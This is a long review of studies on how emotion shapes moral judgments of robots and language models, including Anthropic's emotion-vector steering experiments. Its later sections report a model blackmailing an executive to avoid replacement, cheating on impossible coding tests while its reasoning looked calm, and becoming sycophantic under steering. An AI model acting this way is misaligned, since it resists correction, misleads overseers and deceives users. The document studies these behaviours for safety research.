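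Psychologists have since connected agency with being a moral agent and experience with being a moral patient. When one party hurts another, observers usually see the first as the agent and the second as the patient. If these were the only connections, persuading people that the care robot had feelings would make them more reluctant to damage it, but they would not think it any better at telling right from wrong.

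Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, studied how people judge robots as moral patients. In one experiment with 151 people, some read about robots with a social job, such as keeping lonely people company, and others read about robots with an economic job, such as guiding customers round a shop. A third group read nothing about the robots' jobs. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the social robots' capacity for emotion at 25.9 on average and the economic robots' at 13.5. They rated both at about 68 for cognition. Describing a robot's job as social rather than economic was therefore enough to nearly double the emotion people attributed to it, though both ratings were low.

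In a later experiment, 110 people imagined that an electromagnetic wave was about to hit a laboratory. They could move three of four robots into a shielded room, and they rated how willing they were to sacrifice each one, from 0 to 7. They were least willing to sacrifice a robot with high social value (2.95), which they also thought would feel the most pain and sadness. This fits the idea that people protect robots they think can feel. But they were only slightly more willing to sacrifice a robot with high economic value (3.60), even though they thought it would feel no more than the two low-value robots, which they were much more willing to sacrifice (about 5.5 each). Participants seem to have protected robots mostly for their value.

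The study concerned the robots' moral standing, meaning how far their interests count. Participants did not judge whether the robots could act rightly or wrongly. A being can have full moral standing without any ability to act rightly or wrongly. For example, everyone must protect a newborn baby even though it cannot be blamed for anything it does.

### Robots and people described as able to feel

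In *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human Transgressors*, Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge an agent that harms someone. They recruited 720 people online and introduced each of them to either a robot or a human, with one of four backstories. One backstory was a default version, and the others gave the character cognitive, "physio-emotional" or "socio-emotional" capabilities. The last two labels suggest bodily feelings and feelings about other people, respectively. Participants then watched a video of the robot or human pushing a person over, and judged the morality of the one who pushed. If the eight groups were equal in size, each would have had 90 people.

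A brochure might give the care robot a cognitive backstory by explaining that it remembers every resident's schedule, a physio-emotional one by claiming that it feels pain when its joints are strained, or a socio-emotional one by claiming that it gets sad when a resident is upset.

Participants thought the robot's pushing of the person was about as intentional as the human's, but they generally rated the robot's morality lower. They attributed more moral knowledge, emotional knowledge and desire to robots with either kind of emotional backstory than to the other robots.

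Participants unsurprisingly attributed more emotional knowledge to these robots, since they had just heard that the robots had emotions. The increase in attributed moral knowledge is more interesting because the labels "physio-emotional" and "socio-emotional" don't imply that a robot has learned any ethics, and all the robots went on to do the same bad thing. Participants seem to have inferred that a robot with feelings would know more about right and wrong. A theory in which experience matters only to being a moral patient would not predict this.

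Any backstory might make a robot seem more like a person, and people might assume that anything person-like has moral knowledge. The comparison with the cognitive backstory is evidence against this explanation, but does not rule it out entirely. The cognitive backstory also described the robot's mental abilities, and robots with emotional backstories still scored higher. However, participants may have thought feelings were harder to engineer than reasoning, and assumed that a company able to build a robot with feelings would also have taught it some ethics.

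The results for humans make that explanation less likely. When the person in the video had a cognitive backstory, participants thought they had less emotional and moral knowledge than the other humans. Participants would not have thought of a person as a cheaper model. People usually assume that a human has feelings, and a description that dwells on thinking may lead them to picture someone cold. If participants assumed that understanding right and wrong has something to do with feeling, that would explain why they credited a robot with more moral knowledge when its description included feeling, and a human with less when the description was all about thought.

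The advantage of the physio-emotional robot, which had bodily feelings, suggests that participants weren't thinking only of guilt and compassion. They may have reasoned that something that can be hurt knows what it does to a person by knocking them down. That would be close to Véliz's view that a moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are.

Greater moral knowledge may count against the robot. Someone who knows that pushing people over is wrong and wants to do it anyway is usually more blameworthy than someone who doesn't know it's wrong. If the nursing home's brochure had described the care robot as sensitive, the daughter might have been angrier about her mother's shoulder, because the robot would have seemed to understand what it was doing.

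Every robot in this experiment had just attacked someone, which may have affected how much of a mind people saw in it. In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Kuester found that participants who read short stories with pictures or watched animations consistently saw less of a mind in harmful robots than in benevolent ones, although they note that people sometimes regard a robot's decision to harm a person as the ultimate proof that it has a human-like mind. It would therefore be useful to repeat the study by Georgiou and colleagues with a robot that helps someone up. An emotional backstory might add less to the mind people see in a robot that already seems kind, or it might add more because people would find the backstory easier to believe.

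### A robot that says it feels guilty

Researchers can tell people in a brochure that a robot has feelings, or they can have the robot show feelings itself. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) had a small humanoid robot called Nao tell people a story in which it was working in a coal mine and saw a runaway train with four miners on board. The robot could have switched the train onto a side rail, where the train would have killed one miner instead. It asked what the listener would have done, then revealed that it had not touched the switch and that four people had died. Lee and colleagues chose this ending because earlier research suggested that people expect robots to save the greater number.

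One version of the robot reported this flatly and added that the outcome would have been different if it had acted. The other said that it regretted not saving the miners and felt guilty and ashamed. It also looked down, and its eyes turned blue. Lee and colleagues showed videos of the robot to 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people online, and another 106 people talked to it in a laboratory in Eindhoven, where the researchers controlled it from another room. Participants rated the robot's agency and experience on scales from 1 to 7, with these averages:

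| | Agency, unemotional robot | Agency, emotional robot | Experience, unemotional robot | Experience, emotional robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Americans online** | 3.95 | 5.08 | 2.72 | 4.06 |
| **Dutch online** | 3.87 | 5.04 | 2.06 | 3.68 |
| **Laboratory** | 3.80 | 5.02 | 2.20 | 3.79 |

People thought the robot that talked about guilt was more able to feel, but they also rated it over a point higher for agency, which covers abilities such as memory. Lee and colleagues suggest that an emotional robot seems smarter. This result held in all three studies and gives another reason to doubt that people keep the two dimensions separate. But part of the effect may have come from livelier behaviour, since the unemotional robot did not move its head or change eye colour. A robot that nodded and flashed green while giving the flat report would have been a better comparison.

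The results about blame and punishment are harder to interpret. Despite the paper's title, the online participants on average blamed the robot slightly more than they wanted to punish it. For the miners' deaths, the Americans gave it 3.1 out of 7 for blame and 2.6 for punishment, and the Dutch gave it 2.6 and 2.2. The title refers to a statistical relationship in the main analyses of the two online studies, where participants' ratings of the robot's mind helped to predict how much punishment they wanted, but not how much they blamed it.

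Lee and colleagues conclude that people may punish a robot because it seems unable to feel, but their figures give this little support. After controlling for what the Americans would have done themselves, those who saw more feeling in the robot wanted to punish it more and blamed it somewhat more. Dutch participants who saw more feeling in the robot also wanted more punishment, except when the robot seemed high in agency too. If the analysis used participants' unadjusted ratings, the relationship reversed only when the agency rating was above about 5.4. It would make sense for people to punish a robot more if they think it can feel, because punishment has little point if the robot won't mind it.

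These analyses also lose the main advantage of an experiment, which is random assignment. Lee and colleagues randomly assigned each person a robot, but they could not control how much feeling that person saw in it. People who readily treat machines as persons may rate a robot's feelings highly and also take questions about punishing it more seriously, even if neither answer causes the other.

In the laboratory, ratings of the robot's mind did not predict blame or punishment. Lee and colleagues describe these participants as unwilling to blame or punish the robot, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. They suggest that people online felt anonymous, whereas those in the laboratory had met the experimenters and may have been more careful about social norms. The groups also differed on the dilemma. About two-thirds of the laboratory participants would have flipped the switch, compared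 with 35% of the Americans and 25% of the Dutch people online. It is therefore hard to know how much of the difference between the laboratory and online results came from sitting in front of a real robot.

The laboratory study also had participants rate the robots' moral standing. The emotional robot received 4.48 and the unemotional one 3.99, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Talking to the emotional robot increased people's compassion more than talking to the unemotional one, but this had no detectable connection with how much they blamed the robot. People whose anger or disgust rose during the conversation tended to blame the robot and want it punished.

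So in the nursing home, the daughter would probably think the robot had more of a mind if it apologized with its head lowered and its eyes blue. These three studies don't show whether she would then forgive it or blame it more.

### What people said after arguing with a robot

The same research formed part of Minha Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Interactional Morality* (2021). Lee concluded from several experiments that whether people believe a machine can be moral depends more on the emotion it displays than on the thinking it displays.

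Lee and colleagues had people bargain over goods with a computer character, varying whether it seemed able to reason and whether it seemed able to feel. The character that could reason but not feel resembled Spock from *Star Trek*. After negotiating, people rated the moral standing of characters with feelings at 4.03 on average and those without feelings at 3.08, while the ability to reason made no detectable difference. In two simpler games about dividing money, both abilities mattered, so feeling did not always count for more. The measure is also ambiguous, because they use "moral standing" both for a claim not to be harmed and for being held to a duty not to harm others. A higher score could mean that people felt they owed the character something, without thinking it any more capable of morality.

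In another chapter, Lee asked people more directly what they thought. Seventy-one people (average age 22) met a Nao robot that introduced itself as Bender. After some small talk, it asked whether they would push a man off a footbridge to save five others. The robot then disagreed with whatever they answered, telling those who would push him that killing is bad and illegal, and those who wouldn't that five survivors are better than one. For half of the participants, a screen beside the robot displayed states such as "thinking" and "disagreeing". Those who saw the screen rated the robot slightly more competent (3.69 versus 3.32 out of 7), but the screen had no detectable effect on how much of a mind people saw in it. This modestly supports the view that displaying thought does little for a robot's moral credit, but Lee didn't vary the robot's emotion in this experiment and so couldn't directly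 compare the effects of displaying thought and emotion.

Participants were willing to let the robot have an opinion. Several told it so, and one changed sides. But many attributed its opinion to its lack of feeling. One told the robot, "you're a robot so you don't feel so much, so it's easier to do". Another called it calculating and without empathy. A third thought it disagreed because it did not know the guilt a person would feel after throwing someone in front of a train.

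These remarks are about different moral capacities. The participant who said pushing would be "easier" for the robot was talking about motivation, since a robot that feels nothing has no horror to overcome. The one who mentioned guilt thought its absence had affected the robot's judgement. Another wrote that if the robot always decided by consulting the law, it would be incapable of showing humanity and would be stuck at an early stage of a child's moral development.

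Participants also called the robot logical or programmed whichever side it took. When it favored pushing, they thought it had counted lives, and when it refused, they thought it was following a rule. Yet Greene's brain-imaging research treated refusing to push as the emotional response, and few people would think a human who refused was cold. Participants probably already believed that robots are unemotional and used that belief to explain whatever this one said. Most had some programming experience, which may have strengthened the belief.

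Lee interprets the comments to mean that the robot is amoral, neither good nor bad because it cannot take part in morality. Some participants thought this could change if the robot learned from the answers of people it talked to or read their facial expressions. Either would give the robot information about feelings without giving it feelings, so at least some of these participants did not think a robot had to feel to improve.

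### How far to trust these impressions

At face value, these experiments suggest that people connect emotion with morality when they think about machines, but the connection might be a mistake. People learn about minds mainly from other people, in whom a lack of feeling is often a warning sign. It may not be one in a machine, which lacks a psychopath's motives for hurting anyone. Wang and Krumhuber think people apply similar rules of thumb to humans and robots, and a rule that works for humans may fail for robots.

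Ordinary opinion carries some weight if the claim is about what words mean. If competent speakers refused to say that an unfeeling thing knows right from wrong, that would be evidence that feeling is part of the concept. But participants in Georgiou and colleagues' study only rated robots with emotional backstories as having more moral knowledge than other robots. A requirement by definition would not produce a difference of degree. A married man, for example, is not a bachelor to any degree. The ratings fit better with the idea that people treat feeling as a sign of moral knowledge, as they might treat grey hair as a sign of experience.

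The experiments are more directly relevant to the claim that a machine needs emotion for others to accept it as moral. Coeckelbergh thinks we can judge one another only by appearances, so for him such acceptance would be a large part of whether a machine can be moral. But the evidence is thin even for this claim. Most participants spent a few minutes with a description, a video or a game, and none depended on the robot. Residents who had lived with an unemotional robot for a year, and had seen it stop every time they asked, might care very little whether it could feel. They might also stop trusting a robot that repeatedly sounded sorry but went on hurting people.

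Researchers could test this by varying a robot's conduct and its apparent feelings separately over several months. Until they do, the main practical lesson may be that a manufacturer could make the care robot seem to know more about right and wrong by adding a sentence about its feelings to the brochure, without changing the robot itself. Residents who believed the sentence might then trust the robot with decisions it was no better able to make than before.

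## Experiments that add emotional wording to moral questions put to language models

If the manager asked a language model whether it was wrong for the care robot to carry on with the lift, the model would give a verdict, even though nobody had built anything like Arkin's guilt variable into it. Developers train such models to predict human-written text, then train them further to give useful answers. In that text, people who describe a wrong are often angry about it, and people who confess to one often say they are ashamed. A model can therefore pick up connections between emotion and blame without anyone planning it. Researchers can also have a model judge thousands of cases, then change one word and ask again, which they can't do with a patient like EVR.

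### Adding an emotion to the story

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, ran this kind of experiment on seven models. They used 4,678 everyday situations that divide opinion, taken from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves or may expect, each already labeled reasonable or unreasonable.

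For each item, GPT-5.1 picked one positive and one negative emotion from a list of twelve. It then added each emotion to the text with a phrase such as "Feeling joy" or "Out of anger", or an adverb such as "proudly". Saim and Jiang did not let it add a reason for the emotion.

In one of the resulting triples, the original describes buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting a dog from a shelter. The positive version begins "Feeling joy, I am buying", the negative version begins "Feeling remorse, I am buying", and the rest stays the same. A model rates all three from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and the shift is a changed version's rating minus the original's. If a model rated the original 4, the joyful version 5 and the remorseful version 3, the shifts would be +1 and −1. One would expect this pattern if pleasant emotions made acts seem better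 and unpleasant ones made them seem worse.

The claims about desert come in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary or your birthday, but not because his brother has died or because you cheated on him. Saim and Jiang checked how often an added emotion reversed a model's ranking of the two pairs. Anger would reverse the ranking if, for example, it lowered the average rating of the reasonable claims from 5.5 to 4.0 and raised that of the unreasonable ones from 3.0 to 4.5.

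| Model | Everyday situations: positive emotion | Everyday situations: negative emotion | Desert claims: positive emotion | Desert claims: negative emotion | Groups reversed: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | +0.90 | −1.09 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | +0.76 | −1.30 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | +0.74 | −0.13 | 14% / 16% |
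| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | +0.79 | −0.10 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | +0.15 | −0.42 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | +0.22 | −0.29 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.44 | 3% / 4% |

Most shifts go in the expected direction, but their size varies widely. The two largest shifts on the everyday situations come from one small model, Qwen-3-8B. Two other models rated those situations slightly more acceptable with a negative emotion added, and the ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash hardly changed. Saim and Jiang conclude that more capable models are less susceptible to emotional wording. The table supports this for these seven models, although they differ in training as well as size.

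Not all of the reversals in the 20% figure are new mistakes. The formula also counts groups that the model ranked wrongly at first and correctly once the emotion was added, and groups where the two averages became equal. A model might also reverse some close rankings if it were asked the same question twice with no emotion added.

### Remorse, relief and the human raters

Remorse was an exception. Although it is unpleasant, it usually made the models rate an act as more acceptable, so a more typical third rating for the puppy would have been 5 rather than 3. Relief is pleasant but often lowered the rating. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse shows the narrator knows they did something wrong, while relief suggests they were expecting trouble. When they left out both emotions, the remaining negative emotions lowered ratings on average in all seven models.

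Given these exceptions, the models seem to have responded to what each emotion usually indicates about a person who has done something questionable. If they had reacted only to whether a word was pleasant, remorse would have had a similar effect to anger. Recognizing what an emotion indicates takes some knowledge of emotions, but a model could have that knowledge without having any emotions itself.

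Four people also rated 100 of the everyday situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion added and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four gave higher ratings with positive emotions and lower ones with negative emotions. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the systematic shifts that models do, and call this a gap in how well the models match human values.

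Four raters are too few to establish that. One of them rated the negative versions 0.85 points higher than the originals, and without that person the average shift for negative emotions would be about +0.04. All four also gave higher ratings when the narrator felt remorse, as the models did. The comparison suggests that Qwen-3-8B reacts to emotion words more strongly than people do, but it is much weaker evidence of a gap between people and GPT-5.1.

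### Whether the changed verdicts are mistakes

Suppose a care home manager gives a language model two incident reports. In one, a nurse writes, "I carried on lifting her after she told me to stop." The other is the same except that it begins "Out of anger". The manager should probably treat the second nurse more severely, because anger is a worse reason for ignoring a resident than, say, fear that she would fall. A model that rated both reports the same would have overlooked the second nurse's motive.

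Saim and Jiang wanted to study emotions that were not directly tied to the act. But "out of anger" describes a motive, and even "feeling joy" describes the narrator's attitude. In another example, a parent cuts off a teenage daughter's internet access, feeling relief in one version and sadness in the other. The sad parent seems to have done it reluctantly. Strawson used the example of a trodden hand to argue that attitudes like these matter to blame, so a changed rating may be a correct response to a changed story. The reversals in the desert claims are harder to defend, because compassion does not make it reasonable to expect dinner for having cheated.

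The instructions to the models are another problem. Saim and Jiang showed each model all three versions together, told it to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added", and asked for a sentence comparing each emotional version with the original. These instructions might have led a model to judge the versions differently when it otherwise would not have, and the smaller models may just have been more easily influenced by them. Showing each version in a separate conversation would have been better.

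Other small changes in wording can affect verdicts at least as much. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum. Given the same prompts again, the models contradicted themselves in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Retelling a post from a different point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% in a smaller sample. Adding remarks about who was to blame, such as the narrator's self-criticism or the opinions of friends, changed only 10.8%.

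One of those remarks, that the narrator felt they had messed up, tended to make the models blame the narrator more, which seems to conflict with the result about remorse. But the models answered different questions in the two experiments. An admission is evidence about who was at fault, whereas remorse may make the whole situation seem more forgivable, and the same nurse can be at fault in a forgivable situation. Denying fault did not help either. In one post, a man had questioned whether his anxious girlfriend should have caffeinated tea. When he ended by saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong, instead of asking whether he had, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

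### Emotional passages about something else

In the experiments where people smelled something foul before judging an act, the smell had nothing to do with the act, so the story stayed the same. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with language models in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected short passages about mildly pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a bad smell. The model read one of these passages, then the word "Later", then a choice between two actions, one of which broke a common moral rule.

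Unpleasant passages made all four models less likely to choose the moral action than neutral passages did. The largest effect was in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. In cases with a clearly right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages lowered its probability of choosing the moral action by over 30% on average compared with no passage. Pleasant and neutral passages lowered it too. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most a little over 10% in any model. Much of the drop in Llama-3.2-3B therefore seems to come from putting any irrelevant text before the question.

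Unpleasant passages generally made the models judge other people's behaviour more harshly, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Unpleasant photographs had only a slight effect on the two models that saw them. Shaw and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and how much the passages swayed it, which is a reason for caution about Saim and Jiang's claim about capability. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, but letting them reason before answering reduced the effect.

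Both the passages and the choices addressed the reader as "you". After reading about a messy roommate, one model wrote in its reasoning that the user might be in a bad mood, and considered how that might affect the user's decision. It was predicting what a person who had just had that experience would do. This differs somewhat from the smell experiments, where volunteers sat next to a dirty bin and were not asked to imagine someone who was disgusted.

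The task may also matter. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* reports that opening a question with a sentence about the user's emotion usually changed models' accuracy on standard tests only slightly, though the effect varied with the task, the model and the emotion. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) warns that emotional context can alter some aspects of models' behavior over a series of decisions, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the models.

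### Feelings that models overlook

An earlier study, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and Van Nuenen, 2025), seems to have found the opposite problem. The researchers gave seven models, most of them small or already out of date, 10,826 posts from the Reddit forum and compared the models' explanations with those of human commenters. They sorted the explanations by six themes, including fairness, harm and feelings. The models mentioned feelings less than any other theme, and less often than people did. When GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude Haiku mentioned feelings, it was much less likely to clear the narrator of blame.

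In one post, a young woman with social anxiety asked her sister to buy her an emergency contraceptive from a shop, and the sister told her to do it herself. The top human comment said that this was no time to teach someone a lesson, because the young woman's life might be about to change completely. Most of the models treated the post as a question of whether people should face their fears, and Claude Haiku praised the sister for encouraging independence. Sachdeva and Van Nuenen take this as a failure to infer emotional context. But the models also missed the practical point that the contraceptive was urgent, and two of them did criticise the sister for a lack of empathy.

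The same model could give emotion too little weight in one test, as these models may have, and too much in another, as Saim and Jiang's may have. In the post about the contraceptive, a reader has to work out from the details how frightened the sister might be. In Saim and Jiang's experiment, the emotion is a single word at the start of a short sentence, and the instructions ask about it. A model might react strongly to an incident report that said "she was terrified" but miss the same fear in a report that said she went rigid and gripped the rail. That would be a serious problem in a care robot, because frightened residents don't always say they are afraid.

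The studies also used different models and measured different things. A model can mention feelings in an explanation without letting them affect its rating. To find out whether one model makes both mistakes, researchers could write each story twice, once naming the emotion and once only implying it, and compare the model's verdicts with those of a reasonably large group of people.

### Models that report their own emotions

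Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, asked models about their own emotions instead of adding someone else's to the question. In the game they used, one player divides 30 points with another, either equally or unfairly, with 20 to 10 as the most unequal split. An observer with 10 points can give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the unfair player's points to zero. Before deciding, the observer rates how pleasant or unpleasant they feel, and how strongly, on scales from −100 to +100.

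The researchers compared 1,159 people with 4,068 simulated participants, made up of 1,017 copies each of GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each copy had a description of a real participant to imitate, including scores for emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice. The models punished more than people did, and the cost of punishing affected their decisions less. People punished more as the split became more unfair, while the models accepted an equal split but punished a 16-to-14 split almost as readily as a 20-to-10 split. Unpleasant feelings were also more closely linked to punishment in three of the models than in people. The correlation was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.19 for people.

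Liu and colleagues conclude that the models, especially the two that reason before answering, give emotion more weight than cost, but their statistical analysis can't fully separate emotion from unfairness. If a model follows the rule "punish any unequal split" and also reports displeasure at any unequal split, its reports will predict its punishments very well even without influencing them. Cost also unsurprisingly had little effect on the models' choices, because they had nothing to lose. The human participants had very little to lose either, since each point was worth a hundredth of a yuan.

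To test for cause and effect, Liu and colleagues had the models and people play without reporting any emotion, and both punished less. People also punished less after solving a maths problem on the same kind of grid, so filling in the grid does not explain the effect in people. Liu and colleagues call this the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models, and argue that it rules out patterns inherited from the training text.

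The experiment shows that asking for the report affects the model's decision, but not why. Once a model has written "−80", it continues from text that includes that number, and in human writing, people who say they are outraged by a cheat usually punish him. A pattern learned from the training text would therefore produce the same result. To test this explanation, researchers could secretly replace the −80 with +20 before the model decides, or ask the model to rate how angry a stranger would be. If the stranger's anger increased punishment just as much, there would be little reason to call the original report the model's own emotion.

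This also helps explain another apparent conflict. In Saim and Jiang's study, emotion words generally swayed more capable models less, but in this study, the decisions of the two models that reason before answering were the most closely tied to their reported emotions. A sensible judge might ignore a stray emotion word and still disapprove of an unfair split, and a model that reasons before answering is likely to make its reported emotion and its decision agree.

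### Describing an emotion and changing a state

If a juror changes their verdict after hearing that the defendant acted in anger, they may just have learned something about the defendant. Testing whether the juror's own emotion affects the verdict would require making the juror angry. In experiments on language models, Saim and Jiang told the model about the emotions of people in the scenario, while Shaw and colleagues tried to induce a mood in the model itself. Liu and colleagues asked the model how it felt.

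Experimenters can fairly easily separate a juror's own emotion from the emotion described in a case, because a bad smell reaches the juror by a different route from the evidence. A language model receives nearly everything as text. If a question says a nurse acted "out of anger", those words must change something inside the model for it to respond to them, but that change might only represent the nurse's anger. Neither the wording of the question nor a change in the verdict can show whether the model also has a state that works as its own anger would.

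The shifts also do not show that a model needs emotion to judge. Each model in Saim and Jiang's study rated the version with no emotion word too. That rating may or may not have depended on an emotion-like state in the model, and none of these studies examined the models' internal activity to find out. Researchers can test this by changing a model's internal activity while it processes the same incident report. If its verdict on the nurse then changed, the text could not explain the difference.

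## Experiments that change emotion representations inside a language model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic, without changing the text the model read. They mainly tested the model's preferences and behavior, rather than its judgments of other people.

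The researchers had reason to expect something like emotion inside the model. In human writing, a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so tracking emotions helps a model predict the text. Anthropic also trained this model to answer as a character, an assistant called Claude. Where that training doesn't cover a situation, the model may rely on what it has learned about how people behave.

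### Finding an emotion vector

A language model computes a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word at each stage of processing. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers for each of 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm", "desperate" and "guilty". They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that way. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the numbers for each emotion, leaving out the opening words, where the emotion might not yet be clear. To get each emotion's vector, they subtracted the average for all the emotions from that emotion's average, which removed whatever the stories had in common, and also removed the main patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral texts.

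As an invented example, suppose the model's activity consisted of only three numbers. If they averaged 4, 1 and 2 over the desperate stories, and 1, 1 and 3 over the stories for all the emotions, the "desperate" vector would be the difference: 3, 0 and −1. To measure how active the vector is in a new text, researchers multiply each number in the model's activity by the matching number in the vector and add up the results. Activity of 2, 5 and 1 scores 5, and activity of 0, 5 and 2 scores −2. To steer the model towards desperation, they add the vector to its activity, turning 2, 5 and 1 into 5, 5 and 0, and let the model continue. Subtracting the vector steers it away from desperation.

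A vector made from stories about desperation might only detect words common in such stories, so Sofroniew and colleagues checked the vectors on other texts. The "guilty" vector responded to a user who had gone to a party and forgotten his mother's birthday. In another test, a user cheerfully reported that he had taken the painkiller Tylenol and his pain was gone. The "terrified" vector was more active when he gave the dose as 8,000 milligrams than as 1,000, with the rest of the message unchanged. This looks like appraisal, because the vector responded to the danger rather than the user's good mood.

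They also compared the vectors' activity at the end of a user's message with their activity just before the model replied. The two were only weakly related, and activity just before the reply better predicted the reply's emotional content (a correlation of 0.87, against 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message). This suggests that the model does not simply carry the user's emotion over into its answer. The "loving" vector, for instance, became more active before the reply whatever emotion the user had expressed.

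### What the model prefers

Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders (4,032 questions), and turned its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The model tended to choose activities that made the "blissful" vector more active (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those that made the "hostile" vector more active (−0.74).

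They then steered with 35 of the vectors, one at a time, while the model read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, a 212-point gain raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 77%. The more strongly an emotion correlated with preference in the unsteered model, the more steering with it shifted preferences; the correlation across the 35 emotions was 0.85. This is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's preferences rather than merely correlating with them.

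The model's dislike of fraud is therefore measured by a type of score that emotion vectors can change. But if the "blissful" vector raised fraud's score by the average amount, that score would still be far below the one for formatting tables, so the model would probably still prefer formatting tables.

The pattern may not hold in every model. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses the system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, emotion activity on preferred tasks correlated with how intense the emotions were, but had no consistent relation to how pleasant they were. Anthropic concluded that the vectors reflected engagement more than positive feeling.

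### Blackmail

Anthropic had earlier devised a test in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does so.

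The "desperate" vector became active when the model read the executive's desperate emails and when it wrote its response. It spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and chose blackmail. Steering showed that the vector could also cause blackmail. Adding "desperate" made blackmail more common, and adding "calm" made it less common. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports a blackmail rate of 72% with "desperate" turned up and "calm" turned down, and 0% with both changes reversed. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) attributes the 72% to "desperate" alone. The effect was clearly large, but because these accounts differ, it is somewhat unclear how much of it came from increasing "desperate" and how much from reducing "calm".

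Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. Anthropic suggests that the model became bolder once it lost its hesitation. Of these results, this one best fits the idea that an emotion-like state can restrain an agent, somewhat as Damasio thought bodily signals hold healthy people back from bad choices.

Moderately strengthening the model's anger representation increased blackmail, but when it was strengthened a lot, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Counting only cases of blackmail could make this look like an improvement.

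Adding a pleasant emotion sometimes made the model behave worse, and adding an unpleasant one sometimes made it behave better. Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, while adding "loving" made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. A care robot with "loving" added might agree with the woman that nobody needs to move her today, and she would get pressure sores.

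Desperation, calm and nervousness are not moral emotions in Haidt's sense, since they mostly concern one's own situation. These results are therefore better evidence about how pressure leads to misconduct than about whether anything like a conscience prevents it. The closest thing to a moral emotion in Anthropic's examples is the "angry" vector, which became active when a user asked for help increasing product use among young, poorer customers who spent heavily. This response resembles indignation. To test whether it helps the model recognize such a request as harmful, researchers would have to suppress the vector and check whether the model still objected.

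### Cheating without visible emotion

In another test, the model had to write programs to meet impossible requirements. One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than any honest method could. After its first attempt was too slow, the model identified a mathematical property that all the test lists shared, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Activation of the "desperate" vector was low at first, rose after each failure, spiked when cheating came up in the model's reasoning, and fell once the tests passed. Across a set of such tasks, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

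When Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the "calm" representation, the model's text was often visibly agitated, with outbursts in capital letters and a remark in which it wondered whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding the "desperate" representation increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning was composed and methodical, so a reader would have had no warning.

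This is a serious problem for judging a machine by the emotions it expresses. By speaking in an even voice, the care robot avoids pretending to have feelings, but that voice could also conceal a state that makes it cut corners. The residents couldn't detect that state, although an engineer with access to the vectors might. Anthropic proposes monitoring the vectors for spikes of desperation or panic, and warns that training a model not to express emotion might only teach it to hide its internal state. However, the researchers induced the desperation themselves, and a model that became desperate because it kept failing might show it more often or less often.

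### Repeating the experiments in other models

Anthropic sells Claude and published this study itself. The results do little to promote Claude, but independent checks would still be useful. Outside researchers can't repeat the steering on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release the numbers that make up the model, so they have used open models.

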